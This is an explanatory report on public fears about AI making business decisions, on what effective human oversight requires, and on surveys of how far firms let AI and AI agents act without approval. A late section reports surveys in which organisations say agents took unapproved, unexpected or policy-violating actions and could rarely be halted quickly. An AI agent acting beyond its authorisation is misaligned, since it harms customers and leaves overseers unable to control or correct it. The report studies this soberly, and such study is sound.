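# AI and Human Decision-Makers in Business: Public Fears and the Evidence on Lost Oversight

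## What people fear and what losing oversight means

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions that employees once made using their own judgement, such as whom to interview, which loans to approve, what prices to charge and which insurance claims to pay. Sometimes an employee still decides, with a recommendation from the software. In other cases the software decides while an employee monitors it, or no employee reviews the individual case. Monitoring of this kind is usually called human oversight, which *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operation or effects. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for systems it classes as high-risk.

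Public argument about this change tends to conflate three kinds of loss. An employee can lose a job to software, or keep the job but lose decision authority, which is the power to make a decision or to change it before it takes effect. A firm or a manager can also escape accountability, the duty to answer for a decision and bear its legal, financial or professional consequences, even when everyone keeps their job and continues to sign off on decisions. A loan officer who approves whatever the software proposes may have lost her decision authority in practice but kept her salary and her liability. Pollsters have asked a great deal about jobs, but much less about decision authority and accountability.

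### Losing one's job

The polls agree closely on employment. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of US adults think AI will lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while only 5% expect more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a poll conducted with Bentley University that asked about the next ten years. In that poll, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, up from 73% a year earlier. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% thought AI was likely to decrease "the number of job opportunities for people", up from 56% in April 2025.

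People gave milder answers to a more mildly worded question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI's impact on "employment and jobs" over ten years would be positive, negative or equally both. About 58% chose negative and 23% chose equally both.

The pattern holds in Britain. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling company Opinium asked people which of two statements came closer to their view. Most of the public (57%) chose the statement that AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates and cause widespread unemployment, while 17% chose the statement that it will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates. Among employers, polled separately, more chose the second statement than the first.

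People are much less worried about their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. Annenberg found that 29% of all adults worried about losing their job or some of their hours, or about four in ten after excluding the 30% who were not working. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025, in which 11% said AI was very likely to replace their current job within five years and 56% said it was not likely. Ipsos also found that countries differed widely in their expectations about jobs in general. About two thirds of respondents in the United States and Canada expected AI to eliminate jobs, while more than 60% in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico and India expected it to create more than it eliminates.

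None of this shows what people think about who should make decisions. Someone can expect banks to employ fewer loan officers without having an opinion on whether the remaining officers will be able to overrule the software. Pew's long-running question on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited has the same limitation. The share answering "more concerned than excited" rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, but the answers don't show what people are concerned about.

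### Being judged by a machine

The most direct evidence on decisions comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a Rutgers-led survey project. It asked about hiring, lending, parole, college admissions and the order in which patients receive a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final choice "without human supervision", according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted AI to have no role at all. Others would let AI assist but not make the final choice, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. Unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't explain these views, since 72% of respondents had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used one every day. Most respondents (76%) also wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers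 or applicants.

Being managed by software is about as unpopular. When Quinnipiac asked people whether they would take a job in which an AI program supervised them directly and assigned their tasks and schedules, 80% were unwilling and 15% were willing.

Doubts about accuracy explain part of this reluctance. Gallup found that fewer Americans now than in 2023 think AI is worse than people at driving, financial advice or medical advice, but their low opinion of its hiring recommendations has hardly changed. In another question, Quinnipiac tried to remove accuracy as a concern by asking what people would rely on if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% chose the AI alone, and 81% wanted the AI and a human together. Respondents may value having a human read the scans for reasons other than accuracy, such as having somebody to question afterwards,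 or they may not have believed the premise. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Distrust of machines also overlaps with distrust of the firms that run them. The best-known question on this, as worded in Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), is "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" In 2026, 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from the 31% that Gallup (2025) had recorded the year before. The word "responsibly" is broad, however, and a respondent might have been thinking of layoffs, personal data or an unfair refusal of credit.

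### Nobody being in charge

Pollsters have paid the least attention to the fear that no person controls the outcome. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's essay from July, describes a question that pitted worry about AI disrupting the economy against worry about AI falling out of human control. Voters leaned toward the economic worry. The essay gives neither percentages nor a sample for that question, so the result is weak evidence. The phrase "out of human control" may also bring to mind a runaway machine more readily than a bank where no employee can reverse a refusal.

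A related worry is that control is concentrated in the wrong hands, which is nearly the opposite of worrying that no one is in control. In a CBS News (2026) poll of US adults on May 13–15, 78% thought that AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power, and the same share thought the aim was to replace human workers. The Foundation for American Innovation's pollster also heard young Americans in focus groups speak of power moving from workers toward employers.

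The Rutgers-led question comes closest, because it includes the phrase "without human supervision". But it measures what people would permit, not whether they think a supervisor, where a firm provides one, can change anything. Annenberg asked what impact people expect AI to have on 13 areas, from utility bills to children's safety online, but not about who makes decisions.

Pollsters chose their respondents in different ways, and this affects how much precision the figures deserve.

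| Poll | Fieldwork | Respondents | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University | July 5–August 1, 2026 | 5,154 US adults | Online with quotas; not random |
| Gallup | May 4–11, 2026 | 3,270 US adults | Gallup Panel, probability-based |
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Members of Pew's American Trends Panel |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 US adults, 800 of them employed | Random-digit dialling, live interviewers |
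| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026; own-job question February 17–March 20 | 1,320 and 1,330 US adults | Online panel, probability-based |
| King’s College London | April 16–22, 2026 | 2,000 UK residents aged 16 or over | Weighted to match the population |

For the Rutgers-led survey, the market research company PureSpectrum filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, and the researchers then reweighted the answers by education, internet use and other factors. The sample has no margin of error in the ordinary sense because nobody knows how likely any given adult was to be included. The finding that fewer than one in ten people accept AI making the final decision unsupervised would hold even if the sample were considerably biased, but the 34% who accept AI assistance in hiring could be off by several percentage points.

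### Four steps of delegation

Firms can hand over a decision in four steps: AI advises; AI recommends and a person signs; AI acts and a person can stop it; AI acts alone. Most respondents reject the last step, which gives a machine the final say. A hypothetical loan application shows what changes between the steps. A baker asks her bank for 40,000 dollars to buy an oven. She had no sales for three months because a burst water main closed the street. The bank's software has no information about the water main, so it treats the gap in her accounts as a sign of a failing business.

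When AI only advises, the loan officer has full authority over the decision. She reads the file, calls the baker, and asks the software to estimate the risk of default. The estimate is high, but by then she knows about the water main, so she approves the loan anyway.

Suppose the bank changes the procedure so that AI recommends and a person signs. The baker's application now arrives on the officer's screen already marked "decline", with a button to confirm. There is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The officer can still override the recommendation by rejecting or changing it, but whether she does depends on how the bank has organised her day. She may well find out about the water main if she has half an hour and a telephone, but will probably just confirm if she has two hundred files to review at ninety seconds each.

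At the step where AI acts and a person can stop it, the software issues the refusal itself. The officer watches a list of outgoing decisions and can stop any of them before the letters go out in the evening. Specialists call this a human on the loop. If the officer does nothing, the bank now turns the baker down, whereas before the application would have stayed open. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes on-the-loop supervision as tending to focus on exceptions, and a small bakery with falling sales does not look like one.

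When AI acts alone, the refusal reaches the baker within seconds and no employee sees it. Managers may still set the lending policy and read the monthly default figures, an arrangement that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls "over the loop". But nobody had decision authority over her case when the AI refused her. The baker can complain, and the bank may reverse the refusal a month later, but by then the oven may have gone to another buyer.

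Some oversight can survive even here. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study results in aggregate and then retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer, whose staff enforce laws and contracts. An analyst at the bank might notice after some weeks that the software keeps refusing businesses with short closures and have it retrained, which would help later applicants but not this baker.

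The steps describe where a person stands in the process, not how much she can do from there. Effective oversight is review by someone with the time, information, skill and power to notice a wrong decision and change it. Nominal oversight, or rubber-stamping, exists on paper but could not change the outcome in practice. Oversight loss is a fall in effective oversight, whether or not a person still formally signs off. A bank can lose oversight without changing steps if it raises the officer's quota from twenty files a day to two hundred. It can also move from signing to stopping and lose very little, if the signature had become a formality and the new monitoring screen comes with good alarms and enough staff.

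According to Gaube and colleagues, the most serious outcome is badly designed oversight that creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, have made the fullest attempt to specify those means. They assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

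The loan officer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. What counts as enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may call for a stop button, but with software that ranks university applicants, being able to disregard the ranking may be enough. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default, as would happen if the loan officer's overrides went to a mailbox that nobody opened.

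The officer needs epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. This knowledge need not be perfect. She needs some way of learning about the water main, even if she does not understand the mathematics of the credit model.

Self-control is the capacity to choose a course of action and carry it through. A drunk or exhausted overseer lacks it. A sober and rested overseer may also lack it if the work is too dull, which is a fault in the design of the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal mind would wander.

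Finally, the overseer must have fitting intentions, meaning she must want to reduce the risks with due regard to the interests of others. An overseer may fail this condition through ill will, as when a racist overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. In firms, conflicting duties are probably a more common problem. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both select only the best candidates and guard against unfair selection. These duties conflict when the only available remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. A loan officer whose bonus depends on the number of files closed would face a similar conflict.

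Sterz and colleagues derive these conditions from conceptual argument, informed by earlier research, and present them as one workable account among several. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not specify how much of it a given setting requires. Still, unlike a checklist of time, information, skill and power, their account explains how a well-equipped reviewer can fail because her employer rewards her for agreeing.

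The definition also ties oversight to blame. Its first three conditions are together the usual philosophical conditions for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. An officer who could not have changed the refusal is therefore not morally responsible for it, even if her name is on the bank's records. She may still be legally responsible, and Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their definition as a legal one. Having no meaningful choice also seems to change how overseers see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants helped oversee a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one.

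Gaube and colleagues prefer to judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and less severe. A reviewer might satisfy all four conditions and still reduce no harm, because the errors are too subtle for anyone to detect. This makes records of overrides hard to interpret. A reviewer who overrides one recommendation in a thousand may be supervising excellent software, or may have stopped reading the recommendations. To tell which, one needs to know how many of the thousand were wrong and what happened when she objected.

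Time is the first constraint on human reviewers. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI system's grading of student tests. The experts had 20 minutes to review two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the system was likely to misjudge. The study collected experiences from four small workshops, so it does not provide an error rate for reviewers in a company. It does show how qualified people who are told to check everything can be left with no workable way to do it.

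### Automation bias

A reviewer with enough time may still defer too readily to the system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of mistake researchers attribute to it. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as a reviewer would be doing by signing the baker's refusal. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag, such as approving a forged application because no warning appeared.

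The idea is older than present-day AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites 1999 aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI system's wrong answer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is a review of research on general-purpose AI that drew on more than 100 experts. It finds automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and attributes this to people overlooking cues that something is wrong or believing the system's judgement is better than their own. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an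 AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably.

The finding about effort matters for offices because most review screens make it easier to agree than to disagree. Confirming the baker's refusal takes one click, while overriding it might require a written justification. Sterz and colleagues expect that having to file a report after each override could deter people from overriding even when they suspect a mistake. When the software's recommendations are nearly always right, it is also rational for a busy person to turn her attention elsewhere. A long run without bad consequences can produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness", so the overseer of a very reliable system may be the least prepared for a failure.

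Researchers still dispute how strong the bias is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine experiments that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who were paid to get through tasks quickly and had no stake in outcomes such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Three studies that gave domain experts a task matching their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four studies that found no bias had all used experts on suitable tasks. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to examine the recommendations properly. Thirteen experiments are too few to settle the point. Even if the explanation is right, the bias could still occur in companies, since an employee with a high daily quota may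 have as little reason to look closely as an online worker does. Bengio and colleagues also report that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the degree of accountability.

People also override AI systems when they shouldn't, so more overrides do not by themselves mean better oversight. Sterz and colleagues point to research in which reviewers trusted the system too little, or themselves too much, and overrode outputs that were accurate and fair.

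Explanations from the system are a popular remedy for over-reliance, but their effects are mixed. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it when checking the system's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Having people decide before they see the recommendation is more promising. It reduces over-reliance, although Sterz and colleagues note that people like the system less when they are forced to think a case through first. It also takes more time, so a bank saves far less work if a loan officer must reach her own verdict on every application than if she only confirms the system's.

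That lost time may help reviewers keep their skills. Bengio and colleagues describe a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. They call for further studies before anyone draws firm conclusions about lasting loss of skill. If the effect is general, reviewers whose firm lets them stop practising will eventually be unable to recognise the errors they are there to catch.

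## How much decision-making firms report handing to AI

Estimates of how much decision-making businesses have handed to AI come mostly from surveys of the businesses themselves. Regulators, universities and companies that sell AI have all run such surveys. Their headline figures for AI that acts without a person's approval range from 2% to 93%, mostly because the surveys counted different things and worded their questions differently.

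### What British financial firms tell their regulators

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have run four surveys on AI since 2019 among the British financial firms they regulate. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives the results of the third, to which 118 firms replied. Firms reported that 55% of their AI use cases (separate applications, such as a fraud detector or a customer chatbot) involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning the software could make a range of decisions alone but was designed to have human oversight of critical or ambiguous ones. Read literally, that is about 13% of all use cases. Only 2% of use cases had fully autonomous decision-making.

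The firms also rated how much each use case mattered, taking into account factors such as the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's finances. They put 62% in the lowest category and 16% in the highest. These totals don't show whether the autonomous 2% were low-stakes uses, where a firm might well let software act alone. "Semi-autonomous" describes a design in which the software passes hard cases to an employee, but the term is little guide to oversight in practice, because the employee may not have time to think about them.

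The successor survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. It drew 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire with its questions on AI agents. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using other software, and does not only answer questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 had deployed agents, and breaks their use down by how much the agents could do:

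- 80% used agents to support decisions.
- 46% had agents that could execute actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which needed a person's approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which could initiate and execute actions with limited human involvement in real time.

A firm could evidently report several kinds, since the shares add up to far more than 100%.

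Both surveys report a figure of 2%, but in 2024 it was a share of use cases and in 2026 it is a share of firms, or about two of the 105, so the match is not evidence that autonomy has stayed the same. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

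The share of firms is also a poor guide to the share of decisions, because a few firms run much of the AI. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported and 62% of the most important ones. The 2% could therefore represent many consequential decisions if either of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents is among those ten, or hardly any if both are small.

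Firms are most cautious about letting AI make decisions that move money or settle a customer's case. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. More firms let agents write to customers. About 16% already used them for automated customer communications, or 34% including planned deployments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*.

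These reassuring answers are about agents. A conventional scoring model that automatically declines a loan application, like the baker's in the hypothetical case above, may not count as an agent. The older, broader question is a better guide to that kind of decision, and in 2024 the answers to it showed some automation in more than half of use cases.

### Agents elsewhere in finance

The largest international survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), covers 628 organisations, including 203 financial technology companies, 149 traditional financial institutions and 130 regulators. Among the financial firms, 52% were adopting agentic AI, with 29% still running pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. These figures do not show how much authority firms give AI agents, since a bank testing an agent to sort documents counts the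 same as one whose agent pays invoices.

The Cambridge researchers also asked about risks, and 55% of the financial firms named loss of human oversight. Traditional institutions appear to be the most worried, at 60%. Regulators named it less often than firms did, at 42%. A firm can name a risk without having observed it, so the 55% does not measure how much oversight firms have lost.

Software engineering is the most mature use of AI in the industry, with 42% of firms reporting full deployment. The Cambridge researchers argue that AI now produces so much code so quickly that manual review is becoming less effective. If they are right, a bank could still require a programmer to approve every change and lose oversight anyway, because each programmer has more to read. This is the researchers' interpretation; the survey did not measure how many faults reviewers missed.

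Some regulators no longer think it realistic for a person to approve every action an AI agent takes. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a central bankers' conference that firms were unlikely to be able to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does. Hong Kong's securities regulator also does not require a person to approve each output, but wants controls to match an application's powers and potential impact, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, a Chinese-language news report.

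Estimates of how many financial firms use AI agents vary widely, even within one city. The Hong Kong regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 local affiliates in July and August 2026 and found that 30% used agentic AI in their operations and another 25% were running pilots. A survey by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research between January and July found that only 13% of institutions had implemented it, according to Zhou's *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*. The regulator's focus on large groups may explain much of the difference. Deloitte put "at least moderate" adoption in financial services at 21%, slightly below the average for all industries. The highest of these estimates is from a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, cited by CIO Dive. It found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those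 firms gave them autonomy.

### Software that manages workers

The broadest official evidence from outside finance comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about algorithmic management, the use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of US managers said their firm had adopted at least one such tool. The figure averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan.

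The OECD counted a firm as an adopter if it reported any one of 15 uses, ranging from allocating work schedules to punishing poor performance, so its figures do not show that algorithms make the decisions in nine out of ten American firms. The tools did not have to contain AI. The definition even covers software that collects data about workers without processing the data, so a program that only records working hours could qualify. The OECD itself attributes the high totals to the breadth of its definition.

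Outside the United States, firms have been slower to adopt software that evaluates workers than software that instructs them. In the four European countries, 69% of firms had tools that instruct workers, but only 35% had tools that evaluate them. In Japan, the share for evaluation was 11%. In the United States, the two kinds of tools were about equally common, and more than three quarters of managers reported that their firms provided at least ten of the 15 tools. Across all six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance and 23% used it to reward good performance.

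Few of these managers seem to feel that the software has taken over their decisions. About 60% said it improved the quality of their decisions, which the OECD attributes to better information, greater speed and more autonomy for the managers. This conflicts with the fear that managers will only carry out what a program decides. However, the managers were judging their own performance, and the survey did not include the workers whose shifts and ratings the tools affect.

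Nearly two thirds of the managers who used such tools reported at least one problem with them. The most common, by a narrow margin, was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong, and 27% of managers said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. A manager who cannot follow that logic may have formal authority to overrule the software but not know when to do so.

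### Surveys from companies with something to sell

Technology companies published several surveys in 2026 with much higher figures for autonomy. These companies have a commercial interest in the results. A consultancy can expect more work from clients who think they are falling behind, and a security company can expect more from clients who think they are vulnerable. Respondents may have answered honestly, but the sponsor chooses the questions and which results to publicise.

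Avanade, an IT consultancy, presented one of the largest surveys of how much decision-making firms hand to AI. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, in seven sectors and on several continents. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, for each of five types of AI, more than half of respondents said the AI their teams used could act within defined rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. The share was highest for chatbots and virtual agents, at 59%, and lowest for tools that write text or code, at 54%.

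Two of these categories show how loosely the word "autonomy" can be used, since neither necessarily involves a decision that a person used to make. Robotic process automation, at 56%, is software that repeats fixed clerical routines, such as copying figures from one system into another. It has always worked without approval, because its purpose is to save an employee from doing each step. A text generator that "acts" without review may only have produced a draft that somebody reads later.

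Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches. In the survey, 70% said that AI now decided or acted alone in cases where a person would have had to agree a year earlier. This is closer to a measure of lost decision authority because it compares current practice with the year before. But a company that has stopped checking one trivial action can truthfully answer yes. Respondents also had to rely on memory, and the approval they had in mind may have been a rule that employees were already ignoring.

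JumpCloud, which sells software for managing employees' accounts and devices, published the only figures that track the same practice over time. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026), a post on the company's site, reports that the share of organisations requiring a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. Over the same period, the share allowing AI to take such actions with no human in the loop rose from 11% to 26%. The most common arrangement, at 44%, was automated review after the action.

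The steep fall deserves caution because the post gives no sample size and does not establish that the same organisations, or similar ones, answered both times. If the second group contained more software companies, the figures could have shifted without any firm changing its practice. If the fall is real, it would be the clearest sign in any of these surveys that firms are removing people from important decisions. The post also offers JumpCloud's trends report as a guide to solving the problem.

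*Humans at the Helm of AI*, a report by the analyst firm HFS Research produced with the technology company Altimetrik, points to much less autonomy. It surveyed 505 senior executives at some of the world's 2,000 largest companies, and only 7% said that AI operated with high autonomy in critical workflows. Another 20% reported partial autonomy in selected processes, and 31%, the largest group, said that AI automated defined tasks with human oversight. So commercial sponsorship alone does not produce a high figure, and a survey's wording matters at least as much.

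### Why 2% and "more than half" can both be true

A comparison of the main figures shows that the surveys' percentages are shares of different things, so they need not contradict each other.

| Source | The percentage is a share of | What the answer describes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2024 | AI use cases at financial firms | Fully autonomous decision-making | 2% |
| DIGIT, on the regulators' 2026 survey | Financial firms | Agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
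| HFS Research | Executives at very large companies | High autonomy in critical workflows | 7% |
| Krishna, for JumpCloud | Organisations | High-risk actions with no human in the loop | 26% |
| DIGIT, on the regulators' 2026 survey | Financial firms | Agents that execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Help Net Security, on Avanade | Managers, about their teams' AI | Acts within rules without routine review, or finishes a process without approval | 54–59% |
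| Help Net Security, on Illumio | IT and security decision-makers | Some actions that needed approval a year ago | 70% |
| CIO Dive, on the Cloud Security Alliance | Financial firms that already have agents | "Autonomy", of no stated degree | 93% |

Counting firms instead of applications can by itself create a large gap between survey results. If 100 banks each had 50 AI applications, and exactly one at each bank acted without approval, a survey of applications would find that 2% were autonomous, while a survey asking banks whether they had any such application would find that 100% did. Fifty applications is realistic for a large firm. The Bank of England found in 2024 that large British banks had a median of 39 use cases and large international banks 49, compared with nine for all respondents. Avanade and HFS both surveyed big companies, which are likely to have at least one unsupervised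 system.

Wording explains why the regulators' 2026 figure of 2% is lower than the commercial figures, since the 2% is a share of firms and the commercial figures are also shares of firms or of people answering for them. The 2% had agents that could start something on their own initiative and carry it through. Avanade's respondents only had to say that AI could act within defined rules without routine review. This closely matches another category in the regulators' survey, agents that execute actions within predefined rules, which 46% of firms reported. Avanade's 54–59% is not far above that, especially as Avanade also counted software other than agents.

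The regulators and Avanade therefore broadly agree that around half of firms let some AI act within limits that people have set, but they differ over whether to call this autonomy. Such a system might belong to the third of the four steps of delegation, where AI acts and a person can stop it, or to the fourth, where AI acts alone. Neither survey separates the two, because a system that acts "without routine review" may or may not have somebody watching it.

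The Cloud Security Alliance's 93% is a share of only the firms that have agents. As a share of all the financial firms it surveyed, the figure is about 58%, which again is close to Avanade's range.

Finally, the respondents differed in what they knew and in their motives. Avanade asked managers about their own teams, so its figures show what managers believe the software does. A manager may not know that an engineer has switched on an approval step or that an employee has switched one off. British financial firms were answering their own regulators and might have wanted to seem careful. Executives answering a technology company's survey might have wanted to seem advanced. None of these surveys measured either tendency, but both would widen the gap.

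### Reports of agents exceeding their authority

Several of the same sponsors asked whether AI had done something it should not have. The share answering yes is smaller when the definition of an incident is stricter.

IBM, which sells AI technology and consulting, used the widest definition of an incident. It included agent failures, data leaks, security breaches and errors in decisions based on AI. Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM in September 2026, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Market Business News reports that 80% said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership within the past year. The 80% figure shows that senior people hear about problems with AI, but it doesn't measure how often agents acted beyond their authority. In the same survey, 75% expected agents to have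 some decision-making autonomy by 2027, and 37% said their governance was designed to grow with the number of agents.

In Illumio's survey, three in four organisations had encountered at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign, and about a quarter had seen an agent take an unapproved action. Salt Security, which sells protection for the connections between software systems, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. According to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*, 49.8% knew of or suspected an action by an agent in the past year that was not "intended, expected, or authorized". That figure includes suspected cases and actions that were only unexpected, some of which may have been harmless.

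In a survey for Dataiku, whose software companies use to build and manage AI, The Harris Poll asked 685 chief information officers in eight countries whether an AI agent had violated a policy in a way that affected the business or a customer. TechRadar's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* reports that 31% said yes overall, compared with 53% in Britain. The article offers no tested explanation for the higher British share. British firms might have more incidents, stricter policies, or better ways of noticing violations.

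These totals count organisations rather than actions, so a company whose agent broke one rule once counts the same as a company whose agents break rules every week. Nobody can turn 31% into an error rate without knowing how many actions the agents took. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that unauthorised actions by agents are common enough for a substantial minority of technology chiefs to report one with consequences.

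In Salt Security's survey, only 17.5% of respondents could automatically halt an agent that began to behave unexpectedly in live use. Most could intervene only by hand or by taking the whole application offline. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what a particular agent had done the day before. Of Dataiku's British respondents, 68% believed it would take more than 24 hours to identify a misbehaving agent and limit its impact.

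These answers matter for keeping a human on the loop, which only works if the person watching can step in before the harm occurs. A supervisor who needs a day to find the agent responsible can clean up afterwards and perhaps prevent a repeat, but she has no decision authority over the action itself. The respondents may describe the worst of their systems, since they work in security and Salt Security sells a remedy, but they are also the people who would have to stop an agent.

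### Whether reviewers could change anything

Most surveys cover whether a person is involved but not what that person could do. HFS Research came closer to measuring this by asking executives what happens when an AI recommendation differs from human judgement. Only 26% said that human judgement ultimately prevails, which HFS presents as evidence that human review is hollow. The other answers are less alarming than that suggests. Another 30% said that joint reviews determined the outcome, which may be a good way for people to keep control, and 29% said that it depended on the function or process. Only 14% said that AI's recommendation often carried more weight, and 1% said that decisions defaulted to automation.

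More troubling, only 18% said that leaders and teams could clearly see how AI arrives at decisions. Another 26% received explanations but relied heavily on experts to interpret them, and 32% understood the outputs but not the reasoning behind them. Yet 53% named human-in-the-loop processes among the three main ways their company builds trust in AI, so some companies must be relying on reviewers who cannot see why the software recommends what it does. In the 2024 British survey, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI similarly had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used, largely because other companies had supplied the models.

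Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British financial firms rated highly material in 2026, up from 35% two years earlier, according to DIGIT. Legal 500 reports that for such systems 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurances and contractual arrangements. A loan officer cannot question a supplier's credit model as she might question a colleague, and her employer may know little more about the model than she does.

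Many more firms have AI policies than check their AI systems. DIGIT reports that 94% of the 105 British firms had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Respondents to Illumio's survey were evidently more confident when asked about control in general than when asked about specifics. While 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI accessed their data and systems, 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent took.

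Evidence that does not depend on questionnaires is scarcer. Salt Security compared its survey with technical data from hundreds of its customers' systems, looking at servers that use the model context protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. A third of survey respondents said they had found an unauthorised, hidden or misconfigured MCP server in the past year, and 54% had confirmed or suspected one. The technical data showed MCP infrastructure of any kind in only 22% of customer environments in August 2026, up from 16.7% in January. The figures could both be accurate, because the customers and respondents were different groups and monitoring software can miss what employees have hidden. But the gap suggests that professionals who answer surveys about agents may work at companies that use agents more than most.

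In October 2026 the FCA reported, based on its supervisory work and testing programmes, that some firms had deployed AI before establishing clear governance, and that employees had no clear route for raising problems or challenging decisions when risks emerged. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA counted meaningful human oversight, rather than box-ticking, as good practice. The FCA gave examples but no count, so its findings show that nominal oversight occurs in supervised firms, but not how often.

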